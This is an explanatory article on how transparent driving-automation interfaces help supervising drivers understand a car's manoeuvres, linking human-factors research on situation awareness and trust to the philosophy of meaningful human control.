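# Human-machine interface transparency in driving automation

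## What does a supervising driver have to do, and why is the car's decision logic hidden?

Driving automation refers to systems that steer a car and control its speed for long stretches, unlike emergency brakes and similar devices, which act only for a moment. Most cars sold with such a system still need a human driver to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. When the car moves left or slows on an empty road, the driver seldom learns why, because the reasons stay inside a computer. Researchers approach this problem through the human-machine interface (HMI), which covers all the ways information passes between car and driver, including displays, sounds, speech, lights, and forces on the steering wheel. An interface is transparent to the degree that it lets the driver understand what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

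### What Levels 2 and 3 ask of the human

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2 and 3 matter here because the car drives for long periods while a human stays ready to take over.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. SAE International (2021) tells drivers on its public chart of the levels, "You must constantly supervise these support features". Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's reproduction of the standard's role table, says the driver intervenes as necessary to keep the car safe, judges when it is appropriate to switch the system on or off, and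 immediately takes over the whole driving task whenever the situation requires it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation*, a carmakers' guide, says the Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning".

At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under set conditions. The driver does not have to keep watch but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. SAE International's *automated driving*, an older summary of the levels, calls this a "request to intervene" and defines it as a notification that the human should promptly begin or resume driving.

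In SAE's standard, a level applies to the feature that is switched on at the moment, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 ten minutes later. The standard defines a person's role by what the designers expect them to do, whether or not they do it or are able to. SAE gives the example of a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance to the car in front. That person still has the role of driver.

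In *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, Carsten and Martens (2018) doubt that people can understand these cars. They call the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 "both highly technical and highly tenuous", and ask how someone who has not been watching would know what to do. They also find the levels far too coarse to help a driver, who would rather know whether the car can change lanes, overtake or navigate a roundabout.

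Most drivers who supervise automation use Level 2 systems, and the market has been moving that way. Mercedes and BMW left Level 3 for now while their assistance systems took on more tasks, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. The Chinese news report *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (凤凰网, 2026) adds Stellantis to the list and cites one analyst firm's view that Level 3 works in too few places, costs too much, and gets too little use. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes an industry concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. Level 3 has not disappeared, and Volkswagen obtained permission for road trials in the Chinese city of Hefei, according to *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (Vimal, 2026). But the big investments are going into cars that do nearly everything and still need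 a supervisor.

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the supervising driver's role in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. The driver enters a destination and starts the system, and the car handles steering, speed, lane choice and intersections all the way there. The driver must still "understand what the car is doing and be prepared to take control instantly". Hidden decision logic makes that understanding hard.

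### One round of supervision

Carsten and Martens discuss the example of a Level 2 car approaching a tight motorway curve. The lane markings are clear, the set speed is 130 km/h, and there is no vehicle ahead.

The driver first has to notice the relevant facts: the curve, the speed, the empty lane ahead, and the symbol showing that the system is on. The driver then has to understand what the car is doing. It is holding 130 because that is the set speed and no slower vehicle is in the way, and nothing in its behaviour so far indicates that it has taken the curve into account. Finally, the driver has to predict whether the car will slow down, hold the lane anyway, or run wide. The car may have taken the same curve without trouble last week, when a vehicle in front braked for the bend and the automation slowed with it. A driver who remembers only that the car managed the curve will predict wrongly,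 and the car never displayed the reason it slowed, which would have corrected the prediction.

Next, the driver decides whether to step in. Waiting gives the driver more evidence but less distance in which to act, because at 130 km/h the car covers 36 metres every second. Finally, the driver intervenes by braking or steering, which requires a foot near the pedal and hands at or near the wheel. The cycle then repeats, starting with the driver noticing what the car does in response.

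These five steps combine two older schemes. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next, which covers notice, understand and predict. The human-factors researcher Raja Parasuraman and colleagues described four stages of human information processing. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) lists them as sensing, perception, decision-making and response. Each stage depends on the one before it, so a driver who has misunderstood the car can decide quickly, steer skilfully and still do the wrong thing. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) separates four questions for a similar reason: whether drivers are looking at the road, whether they understand what is happening there, whether they intend to take over, and whether they could control the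 car if they did. These abilities develop at different rates, and success at one does not guarantee the next.

Manual drivers go through the same steps, but their hands are already busy. Carsten and Martens distinguish a control loop (steer, feel the result, correct) from a monitoring loop (watch whether things are going well). A manual driver is in both. Level 2 removes the control loop and relies on the driver to keep monitoring without it, which people are bad at. Carsten and Martens quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who concluded from vigilance studies in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In an earlier driving simulator experiment by Carsten, participants were free to do as they liked and, without encouragement, watched a video for 43% of their motorway time when the car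 both kept its lane and managed its speed. That figure comes from people who had all used the hands-off lane keeping before, driving in a simulator where a crash has no real consequences.

At Level 3 the driver may have stopped the cycle altogether, for example to read. When the takeover request sounds, the driver has to start all five steps from scratch in whatever time remains.

### The concepts, and how researchers measure them

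Carsten and Martens argue for a broad definition of HMI that includes the pedals and steering wheel, which carry information in both directions, and even the motion of the car. A driver who feels the car slow down has learned something about traffic ahead before looking at any screen. Experimenters usually give two groups of drivers different interfaces and measure how the drivers differ, rather than scoring the HMI itself.

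Researchers measure situation awareness, among other things. The direct method is to stop a simulation, hide the scene and ask the participant where the other vehicles were, what they were doing and what was about to happen. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An indirect method is to track gaze, which works during real driving and doesn't interrupt the driver. However, drivers can look at something without understanding it. In Feng's example, a car nearing roadworks asks its driver to look ahead, and the driver glances up and says "I'm ready". The driver may have understood the situation or may simply have obeyed the request, and the eye tracker would record the same glance either way.

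A mental model is the driver's idea of how the automation behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. Drivers carry this model from road to road, whereas situation awareness concerns only the present situation. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* (2018) treats the mental model as a predictor that drivers revise according to the difference between the movement they expected and what the car did. Researchers can test the model by showing someone a traffic scene and asking what the car will do next. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) links inappropriate models to over-reliance and to car behaviour that catches the driver unprepared.

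Carsten and Martens use the aviation term "automation surprise" for moments when the car doesn't behave as the driver expects. Sometimes the car fails to do something expected, such as pulling away when traffic moves again, which is mostly an annoyance. It may also do something unexpected, such as accelerating towards a curve on a motorway exit because it no longer detects a vehicle ahead. This second kind of surprise is dangerous, especially if the driver reacts abruptly.

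Trust calibration is the match between how far a driver relies on the automation and how reliable it is in that situation. It is a different thing from high trust. Carsten and Martens point out that a driver who barely trusts a very unreliable system is perfectly calibrated. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, lay out the possibilities by crossing what the automation does with what the human does about it. Adapted to a car, their scheme looks like this:

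| | Driver lets the automation continue | Driver overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is right | Proper use | Disuse (too little trust) |
| Automation is wrong | Misuse (too much trust) | Proper disuse, if the correction is a good one |

A driver's decisions to rely on the car or intervene can be treated as in signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no judgements. Leaving the car alone when it is right (proper use) is a hit, and intervening when it is right (disuse) is a miss. Leaving it alone when it is wrong (misuse) is a false alarm, and intervening when it is wrong (proper disuse) is a correct rejection. Measuring calibration therefore requires both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. A driver who leaves the car alone in 95% of the cases where it is right is poorly calibrated if they also leave it alone in 95% of the cases where it is wrong.

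Many studies measure trust by questionnaire, but questionnaires are a poor guide to what people do. Carsten and Martens describe work by Miller and colleagues (2016), who asked people whether an automated car could handle certain situations and then put them in those situations in a simulator. Many people intervened even though they had said the car could cope and, more worryingly, others did nothing even though they had said it couldn't. Where researchers can measure them, how often people override the system, where they look and how soon they react are better evidence.

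The usual measure of a driver's response to a takeover request is reaction time, from the signal to the first touch of the brake or wheel. A driver may react quickly but control the car badly, so Feng treats the first control input as an incomplete measure of readiness and also looks at the quality of control. Time to collision measures how urgent the situation is. It is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, so a 60-metre gap closing at 20 metres per second leaves 3 seconds. If two drivers each take 2 seconds to react, one who began with 3 seconds has 1 second left to avoid the obstacle, while one who began with 8 has 6.

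A silent failure is an automation error that comes with no warning or takeover request. Experimenters study such failures by staging them, for example by letting the simulated car drift out of its lane, and recording whether the driver notices and how late. Silent failures also happen outside the laboratory. Carsten and Martens described cars of 2017 in which the automated steering could switch itself off, and the only indication was a steering-wheel symbol turning from green to grey. A driver who was properly watching the road would notice the change only by chance. They mention a worse variant, in which the display indicates that the system detects the lane markings but the car leaves the lane anyway. The display then falsely reassures the driver, who can detect the error only by watching the car's position on the road.

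### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, developed their transparency model for soldiers working with robots, but it has been used far beyond that setting. They define transparency as how well an interface supports an operator's comprehension of an intelligent agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". They then asked what an interface would have to provide to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

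Level 1 of their model covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain that forecast is. These levels could be confused with SAE's numbered levels, so it is safer to call them state, reasons and projection.

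Imagine a car that slows in the right-hand lane of a motorway and then pulls left. An interface showing state would indicate "slowing, changing to the left lane". One showing reasons would add that a lorry is joining from the slip road and needs room. One showing projection would add that the car expects to be back in the right-hand lane in ten seconds or so, and that it is not certain the lorry will merge. The reasons do most of the work if the driver wants to catch a mistake. Someone who can see that the lorry is in fact parked on the hard shoulder knows at once that the manoeuvre rests on an error, whereas "changing to the left lane" gives nothing to disagree with. (Reasons are also what the philosophical principle of meaningful human control turns on, since it requires a system to respond to the reasons of the humans concerned.)

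Endsley's levels build on one another, but those of Chen and colleagues need not. Under time pressure, an operator may do well with only the proposed action and the expected outcome, without the reasoning. This matters for cars because emergencies normally involve time pressure. Chen and colleagues also say that transparency should not be expected to raise trust. If the automation is unreliable, an interface that reveals this should lower trust. The aim is more proper use and more proper disuse, with fewer cases in the other two cells of the table.

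*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives some idea of how the levels affect people. In its experiment, participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while using a display to keep track of a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four versions of the display: state only; state and reasons; all three levels; and all three with markings of uncertainty. With all three levels, participants understood the robot's reasoning better than with state and reasons alone, and they predicted its next state better than with either display that showed fewer levels. The uncertainty markings brought no further improvement. The effects were modest (an eta-squared of about 0.06 for comprehension, on a scale where 1 would mean that the display explained all the differences in scores).

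Two cautions apply when extending these findings to driving. Participants also trusted the robot most when the display showed all three levels, which is desirable only if the robot was trustworthy. And the extra information did not raise their workload, but it has done so elsewhere. Akash and colleagues report that several researchers see a trade-off, in which more transparency increases trust but gives people more to read and process, and that too much detail can distract people from what is critical. This matters in driving because a driver who should be watching the road has little attention to spare for a display. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that would also take a driver's attention, or infer it from slower responses.

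### What an engineer could read out of the car

How much a transparent interface can show depends on how engineers built the software. For two decades the dominant design was modular, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe its stages. Sensors deliver raw data, and localisation finds the car's position on a map. Perception detects and classifies objects, marks the drivable area, and estimates the positions and speeds of surrounding road users. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning generates the car's own path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

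When a car with a modular design brakes hard on an empty street, an engineer can use the logs to trace the fault to a module. The perception module may have detected a pedestrian who was not there, or the prediction module may have wrongly predicted that a parked car would pull out. If both were correct, the planning module may have left too wide a margin. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names this ability to pinpoint the malfunctioning module as the main advantage of the modular design. The advantage is limited because individual modules may themselves contain neural networks, in which case an engineer can see that the perception module detected a pedestrian but not what in the image caused the detection. Still, the modules pass information to each other in terms that humans chose, such as objects, speeds and paths, which are close to the terms drivers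 use.

The modular design also has serious weaknesses, which is why the industry is leaving it. Nobody can write rules for every odd situation on the road. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that each handover between modules discards information from the sensor data that a later stage might have needed.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain, or most of it, with a network that learns the whole task at once. In the simplest version, the network takes in camera images and outputs steering angles and acceleration commands. Engineers first train it to imitate human drivers, then reward good outcomes so that it does better in rare and dangerous situations. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single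 neural network. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the tradeoff as fewer components but a lack of interpretability. If a car running the simplest version brakes on the empty street, its log contains the images, the braking command, and a very large set of intermediate numbers that don't correspond to anything anyone has named.

Few current systems are that simple, though. Guan and colleagues argue that "end-to-end" has become an overloaded term, and show that many influential designs keep internal structure, such as maps of which space is occupied, tokens that stand for individual vehicles or lanes, and several candidate paths with a score for each. These designs are still end-to-end because training shapes all their parts around the final driving behaviour. A bare steering command is hard to interpret, but a planned path can be checked against the drivable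 area and other road users before the car follows it, and could be drawn on a screen. Some newer systems, called vision-language-action models, can also produce text, but the text may not give the real cause of the car's behaviour.

Guan and colleagues distinguish two ways developers can use tasks such as detecting lanes or forecasting traffic. They may train a network on these tasks only to improve its driving and leave the outputs out of the finished system, or they may keep the outputs available while the car drives. Keeping them helps with debugging and safety monitoring, but it can slow the system down and needs extra calibration. Some of a finished car's opacity therefore comes from developers choosing speed and simplicity.

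Even with such outputs, a unified model is harder to diagnose than a modular one. When it performs well, it may be unclear which part is responsible, and joint training can teach it shortcuts. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that relies on the car's own motion and route and underuses the camera images. Until something blocks the road, a supervising driver can't tell whether the car keeps going because the road is clear or only because it was already moving.

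### Where the opacity comes from

A car's decision logic is opaque when the driver cannot see or infer why it chooses a manoeuvre. This opacity has at least three sources, although people often attribute all of it to the "black box" of the neural network. Addressing one source may do nothing about the others.

A black box in the strict sense is a model that nobody can read, including its developers. Better displays cannot solve this problem, because nobody knows the reasons that the display would show. Progress has to come from research on the models or from designs that include a readable component. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe one such design from the chipmaker Nvidia, which runs an end-to-end network alongside a conventional rule-based system and switches to the rules when confidence in the network drops. Engineers can trace what the rule-based system does. The driver would presumably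 want to know which system is in control.

Perhaps much more often, the information exists but does not reach the driver. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) separates three tasks that are often conflated: making a model explainable, turning the result into an explanation, and presenting that explanation to a user who has a job to do. It assigns them to different professions, and a car company can succeed at the first and neglect the last. In this field, "interpretable" mostly means readable by developers, and Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, do not expect laypeople to understand an interpretable model quickly. A fully modular car that logs every intermediate result can be as opaque to its driver as a neural network if the dashboard shows only a green steering wheel.

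Carsten and Martens found that cars in 2017 differed in how they showed lane detection to the driver. Tesla and BMW coloured the lane lines on the display when the system detected them properly. Volvo and Mercedes did not show lane detection separately and signalled trouble through the steering-wheel symbol. Their systems depended on lane detection just as much, so the difference was in the display design.

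Designers have good reasons to leave some information off the display. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the working rate of Tesla's network at 36 cycles per second, and no human could follow even a fraction of that, so designers have to choose what to show. At Level 2, looking at a screen also takes the driver's eyes off the road. Carsten and Martens thought Tesla's detailed picture of surrounding traffic was better suited to building trust than to keeping drivers ready to intervene, partly because it shows what the car has detected, and it is hard to work out from that what the car has missed.

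The last source is change, because carmakers now send new software to cars they have already sold. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) distinguishes updates to applications, such as navigation and user interfaces, from updates to the core system software. In an end-to-end car, an update can replace the driving model itself. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, customers' cars from the carmaker Rivian upload interesting events, engineers retrain the model on them, and the new version goes out over the air. They also report that version 14 of Tesla's software uses a model about 30 times the size of version 12's, takes in sound as well as images, and prompts the driver to intervene much less often. A driver who had learned from version 12 what the absence of a prompt means would have to relearn it.

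An update of this kind can make a driver's accurate mental model wrong overnight without changing anything on the display. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), which discusses AI products in general, explains that companies often release updates silently or describe them only roughly because testing everything a new model can and cannot do is impractical and costly. The carmaker may therefore not have a full list of changes to give drivers.

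Some drivers test each software update themselves to learn how it behaves. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, one participant described trying each new release on the same sections of road. If the car did "something really bad" a few times in one place, that driver stopped using the system there until the next update, then tried again. Another mostly gave up on a release that seemed unsafe in the local area. Repeating the same test is a sensible way to keep a mental model current, but it covers only the roads the driver tests. It also means that drivers find the new version's mistakes while supervising it in traffic.

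## What does it mean to track the reasons behind a manoeuvre?

A driver who tries out each software release on familiar roads learns what the car does there, but not why. Whether the driver needs to know why depends on what it takes to control a car that drives itself. Philosophers have proposed a "tracking condition" for such control, which is that a system is under human control only if its behaviour responds to human reasons. Reason-tracking, by contrast, is done by the driver, who follows the reasons behind the car's manoeuvres.

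Tracking a driver's reasons is separate from showing the reasons for a manoeuvre. A car may slow for every child near the kerb, as its driver would want, but not show why. It may also display the reasons for each manoeuvre and still pass lorries closer than its driver can tolerate. In a steering experiment reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked drivers separately whether the car understood their intentions and whether they understood the car.

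### The tracking and tracing conditions

Meaningful human control is the principle that humans should stay in control of, and responsible for, what automated systems do. It comes from debates about autonomous weapons and won wide support before anyone had worked out exactly what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) present a theory of the principle that is also meant to cover self-driving cars. They point out that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control. For example, someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has neither the information nor the options to influence it.

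Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their theory from an account of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can violate the first requirement by stopping someone from acting on reasons they fully accept. After brainwashing, the mechanism may still respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's, so it fails the second requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they derive one condition on the system from each requirement.

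The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "Respond" has a precise sense here, which they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It concerns what the system would do if things were different. For a car that brakes for obstacles, it means roughly this:

- If there were an obstacle in the car's path, the car would brake.
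- If there were no obstacle in the car's path, the car would not brake for one.

A good record doesn't prove that both hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but only because the photographs of wolves usually had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car that has braked correctly a hundred times may likewise be responding to dark patches on the road that happened to accompany the obstacles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a threshold of reliability short of perfection, which depends on the purpose.

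The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

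The condition requires the same person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The two groups together have all the necessary knowledge, but nobody in either group meets the condition.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable.

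### From getting home to steering now

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count, and which ones. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a scale for sorting these reasons. Veluwenkamp explains it in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), using their example of a car steering right. The driver may intend to leave the motorway, and also wants to go home, get to bed early and do well at work the next day. These are all reasons for the same turn of the wheel. The intention to steer right is proximal, meaning that it is simple and close in time to the action. The plan to get home safely is more distal because it is further from the action, covers more, and affects the steering only through many smaller intentions.

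The scale builds on the work of the traffic psychologist John Michon, who in 1985 divided driving into strategic, tactical and operational tasks. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, describes four levels of reasons that result from adding a normative level at the distal end. Applied to a car that brakes near a cyclist, they look like this:

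| Level | What the reasons concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative (most distal) | Moral values and laws | Cyclists must not come to harm |
| Strategic | The goals of the trip | Get home safely |
| Tactical | The manoeuvre of the next few seconds | Leave the cyclist room |
| Operational (most proximal) | Immediate control | Brake now |

Michon's levels describe tasks that one driver performs, whereas the scale describes reasons, which can belong to people far from the car. For example, lawmakers have a reason for setting a speed limit, and a car that obeys the limit responds to their reason as well as to its driver's.

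The scale also helps to explain how a car can respond to every command and still not be under meaningful human control. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that proximal tracking can be "impeccable" while distal tracking fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a 2016 crash in which an automated system mistook a large white lorry for sky, and the driver died. The car was responsive to proximal reasons, since pressing the brake pedal would have slowed it, but it did not respond to the driver's distal reason to arrive safely.

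Veluwenkamp also distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief that the road is clear together with a wish to keep going. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If a cyclist is about to come out from behind a hedge, the driver has a normative reason to brake, even without knowing the cyclist is there. "Normative" is broader here than in the table, since it can apply at any of the four levels. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires a system to track normative reasons, because people acting under hypnosis or from addiction also have motivating reasons but are not in control.

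This seems right for cars, since much of the value of automatic braking lies in acting on facts the driver has missed. But it complicates supervision, because the better a car responds to such facts, the more often its actions will look like mistakes to the driver.

### Why did the car brake?

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 80 km/h on a straight country road. The weather is dry, there is no vehicle ahead, and the car brakes. The driver can see no cause. At least three explanations fit, and each calls for a different response:

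| Reason for braking | What the driver should do | What is likely to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The system took a shadow for an obstacle | Check that the road is clear, then press the accelerator before a following car gets too close | The same error at the next similar shadow |
| The map wrongly gives a limit of 50 km/h | Check the road signs, then correct the set speed | The car stays slow until the faulty stretch of map ends |
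| A cyclist behind a hedge is about to pull out | Let the car brake, look for the cyclist, and be ready to brake harder | The car may have to stop |

No single habit works in all three cases. Pressing the accelerator is right when the car brakes for the shadow, because braking there risks a collision from behind, but doing the same when the car brakes for the cyclist could kill the cyclist. With the wrong speed limit, pressing the accelerator helps only until the driver lets go, when the system returns to the wrong limit.

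Whether a driver should override the car's braking depends on how likely a real hazard is and how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that there is a real hazard, *H* the expected harm of overriding the brakes when there is one, and *h* the expected harm of letting the car brake when there isn't. Overriding does less harm on average only if *pH* < (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently *p* < *h*/(*h* + *H*). If *H* is 20 times *h* (an invented figure), the driver should override only if the chance of a real hazard is below 1 in 21, or about 5%.

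A driver who knows the car's reason can judge the current case. Otherwise, the driver has to estimate *p* from experience, and a week of false alarms will lower that estimate, so it may be below the threshold on the day the cyclist is there.

As with the lorry parked on the hard shoulder, the driver can compare the displayed reason with the road and find an error that the system hasn't detected. For the shadow, the display would show "obstacle ahead", and the driver would look and see only a shadow. "Limit 50" would prompt the driver to check the road signs, and "cyclist, right" to check the hedge.

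The comparison can still fail. A driver who looks at the hedge and sees nobody can't be sure that nobody is behind it. Looking also takes time, and a car at 80 km/h covers about 44 metres in two seconds, or somewhat less if it is braking.

The level of the reason matters too. The car would brake for the shadow and the cyclist for the same distal reason, to avoid a collision, although the facts differ. A message such as "braking for safety" would accurately state the aim in both cases but wouldn't help the driver tell them apart.

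Drivers call this kind of unexplained braking "phantom braking" when there turns out to be no hazard. Suryana suggests visual or auditory cues that explain why the car braked. An explanation is not enough for drivers who cannot override the braking, and Suryana also cites research by Paula and colleagues (2023) in which 78% of drivers were unable to do so.

### Four properties of a system under control

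Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the two philosophical conditions into four properties that engineers could design for. In their view, a system that completely lacks any one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, though a system with all four might still fall short.

Carmakers already specify the conditions in which a system can work, such as certain types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to specify a moral domain as well, meaning where and how the system ought to work given the values at stake, and to keep the system within it. A system may be capable of uses that aren't acceptable, just as a hammer can be used as a weapon.

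The humans and the automated system need shared representations, which are compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings, who is doing what, and each other's abilities and limits. These pictures should include the human reasons that matter in the situation, and both the humans and the system should be able to update them. A dangerous mismatch arises when the driver assumes the car is in control while the system treats the driver as in control.

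The driver's and the system's pictures of a situation can be compatible without being identical or complete. Designers have to decide which details each side needs, for example whether a car needs only a pedestrian's position and path or also their age and intentions. The driver needs a working mental model of the car, which can come from training, messages, or watching a car that behaves predictably. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also mention systems that use their behaviour to test whether the human is aware of the system's intentions before committing to a decision. For instance, a car might begin a lane change slowly to give the driver time to object. On the country road, the driver's picture is of an empty road, while the system's includes something to brake for. A transparent interface would expose this mismatch while there is still time to resolve it.

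**Ability and authority to match responsibility.** Following earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, they state the requirement as an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. This ability includes perceiving the situation, getting and analysing the relevant information, deciding, and acting in time. If a car alerts its driver at the last second, the driver has full authority over the brakes but very little ability to use them well.

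Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system should be aware of their responsibility when they make it. It should also be possible to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. An investigator might be able to do this using a detailed log that gives the driver no information during the journey.

### Does opacity take away control?

The case for transparent interfaces often rests on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

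1. The driver cannot see or infer why the car chose a manoeuvre.
2. A driver who does not know why the car did something cannot tell whether it was a mistake.
3. A driver who cannot tell whether it was a mistake cannot judge when to step in.
4. A driver who cannot judge when to step in does not have meaningful control.
5. Therefore, the car is not under meaningful human control.

Drivers need to know the car's reasons to recognise its mistakes only when a manoeuvre is ambiguous. When the car brakes on an open road, for example, a mistake and a good decision look the same from the driver's seat. If the car drifts towards a motorcyclist, the driver can see that this is wrong without an explanation.

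The link from recognising mistakes to having control is more secure. Veluwenkamp makes the same point about people who supervise a system's recommendations. If they have too little information to assess a recommendation, they may not know enough to judge when to intervene, and others can't appropriately hold them responsible for the choice.

The conclusion mistakenly moves from the driver to humans in general. A system can satisfy the tracking condition even if the driver doesn't understand the system. Taxi passengers seldom know why the driver brakes, but the taxi responds to their wish to get home and to lawmakers' wish that it keep to the speed limit. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to the column of mercury in a thermometer, which varies with the temperature. The mercury would do so even if nobody in the room knew how a thermometer works.

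A defender of the argument could answer that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise calls for results that people can verify. Opacity makes verification harder, but engineers can change the situation and observe whether the system's decisions change with it, even if they can't interpret the model inside it. *CARE Drive* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating how well vision-language models respond to reasons in driving, and other researchers build explicit human reasons into the car's planning. Testers can check a system's responses before a car is sold, without requiring the driver to understand the system.

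The driver's understanding must therefore matter for another condition of meaningful human control, and tracing is an obvious candidate. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) treats tracing as a matter of degree. The more practical skill and theoretical knowledge of the system a person has, the more meaningful control they have. Drivers could certainly use help with both, and interfaces could provide it. The project's researchers held a focus group with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought that nobody was, or felt, responsible for making sure drivers understood the assistance systems in their cars.

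Tracing requires less than reason-tracking does. At least one person must understand the system's capabilities, but that person could be an engineer rather than the driver. Even a driver who has this understanding may know that the car sometimes brakes for shadows but not whether it is doing so now.

Attempts to measure tracing can also miss the driver's problem. Santoni de Sio and colleagues present a scoring method by Calvert and colleagues (2019), which rates each person involved on a six-point scale for operational control, involvement, understanding of the system, and understanding of their own moral responsibility. The method takes the highest score anyone achieves on each aspect, and the lowest of those four scores is the final result. Suppose an engineer gets top marks for understanding the system and very low marks for understanding their own responsibility, while the driver's scores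 are the reverse. If the scores for control and involvement are also high, the method as described gives a high result even though no single person has both kinds of understanding, which is the same gap as with the programmers and commanders.

Shared representations require more of the driver's understanding because they must be up to date and include the reasons that matter in the current situation. How much the driver needs to know still depends on the driver's task.

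The driver's ability to correct the car gives the clearest answer. A Level 2 driver is responsible for catching the car's mistakes, but can't recognise some of them without knowing the car's reasons. If the car doesn't show these reasons, the driver's responsibility exceeds their ability, which violates the ordering that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set out. This conclusion is narrower than the original one and better supported. It also means that an interface only has to explain the reasons that bear on whether and how the driver should intervene.

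Knowing the reasons for a manoeuvre is not enough either, because a driver who knows exactly why the car is braking but can't override it still lacks control. Suryana concluded from interviews with Tesla drivers that the company's systems do not fully satisfy the requirements of meaningful human control, partly because the systems themselves failed in bad weather and on poorly marked roads.

### Could designers and regulators hold the control instead?

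Someone could object that the driver's reasons are the wrong ones to examine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow a system to be under meaningful human control when it tracks the reasons of designers, lawmakers or policymakers, and not always those of its user. They expect automated cars to follow society's traffic rules, and possibly not a driver's eccentric reading of them. They add that planners could build separate lanes so that a car unable to deal safely with cyclists never meets one.

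Other writers make similar points about AI in general. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) argues that explanations should fit the recipient's role, which suggests that a regulator may need to see much that a user doesn't. Baum and colleagues discuss AI agents that take many small actions on someone's behalf. Checking every action would defeat the purpose of delegating, so they propose that people exercise control in advance by setting goals, limits and conditions for handing decisions back. If a carmaker and a regulator have done this well, perhaps the person in the driver's seat needs no more insight than a train passenger.

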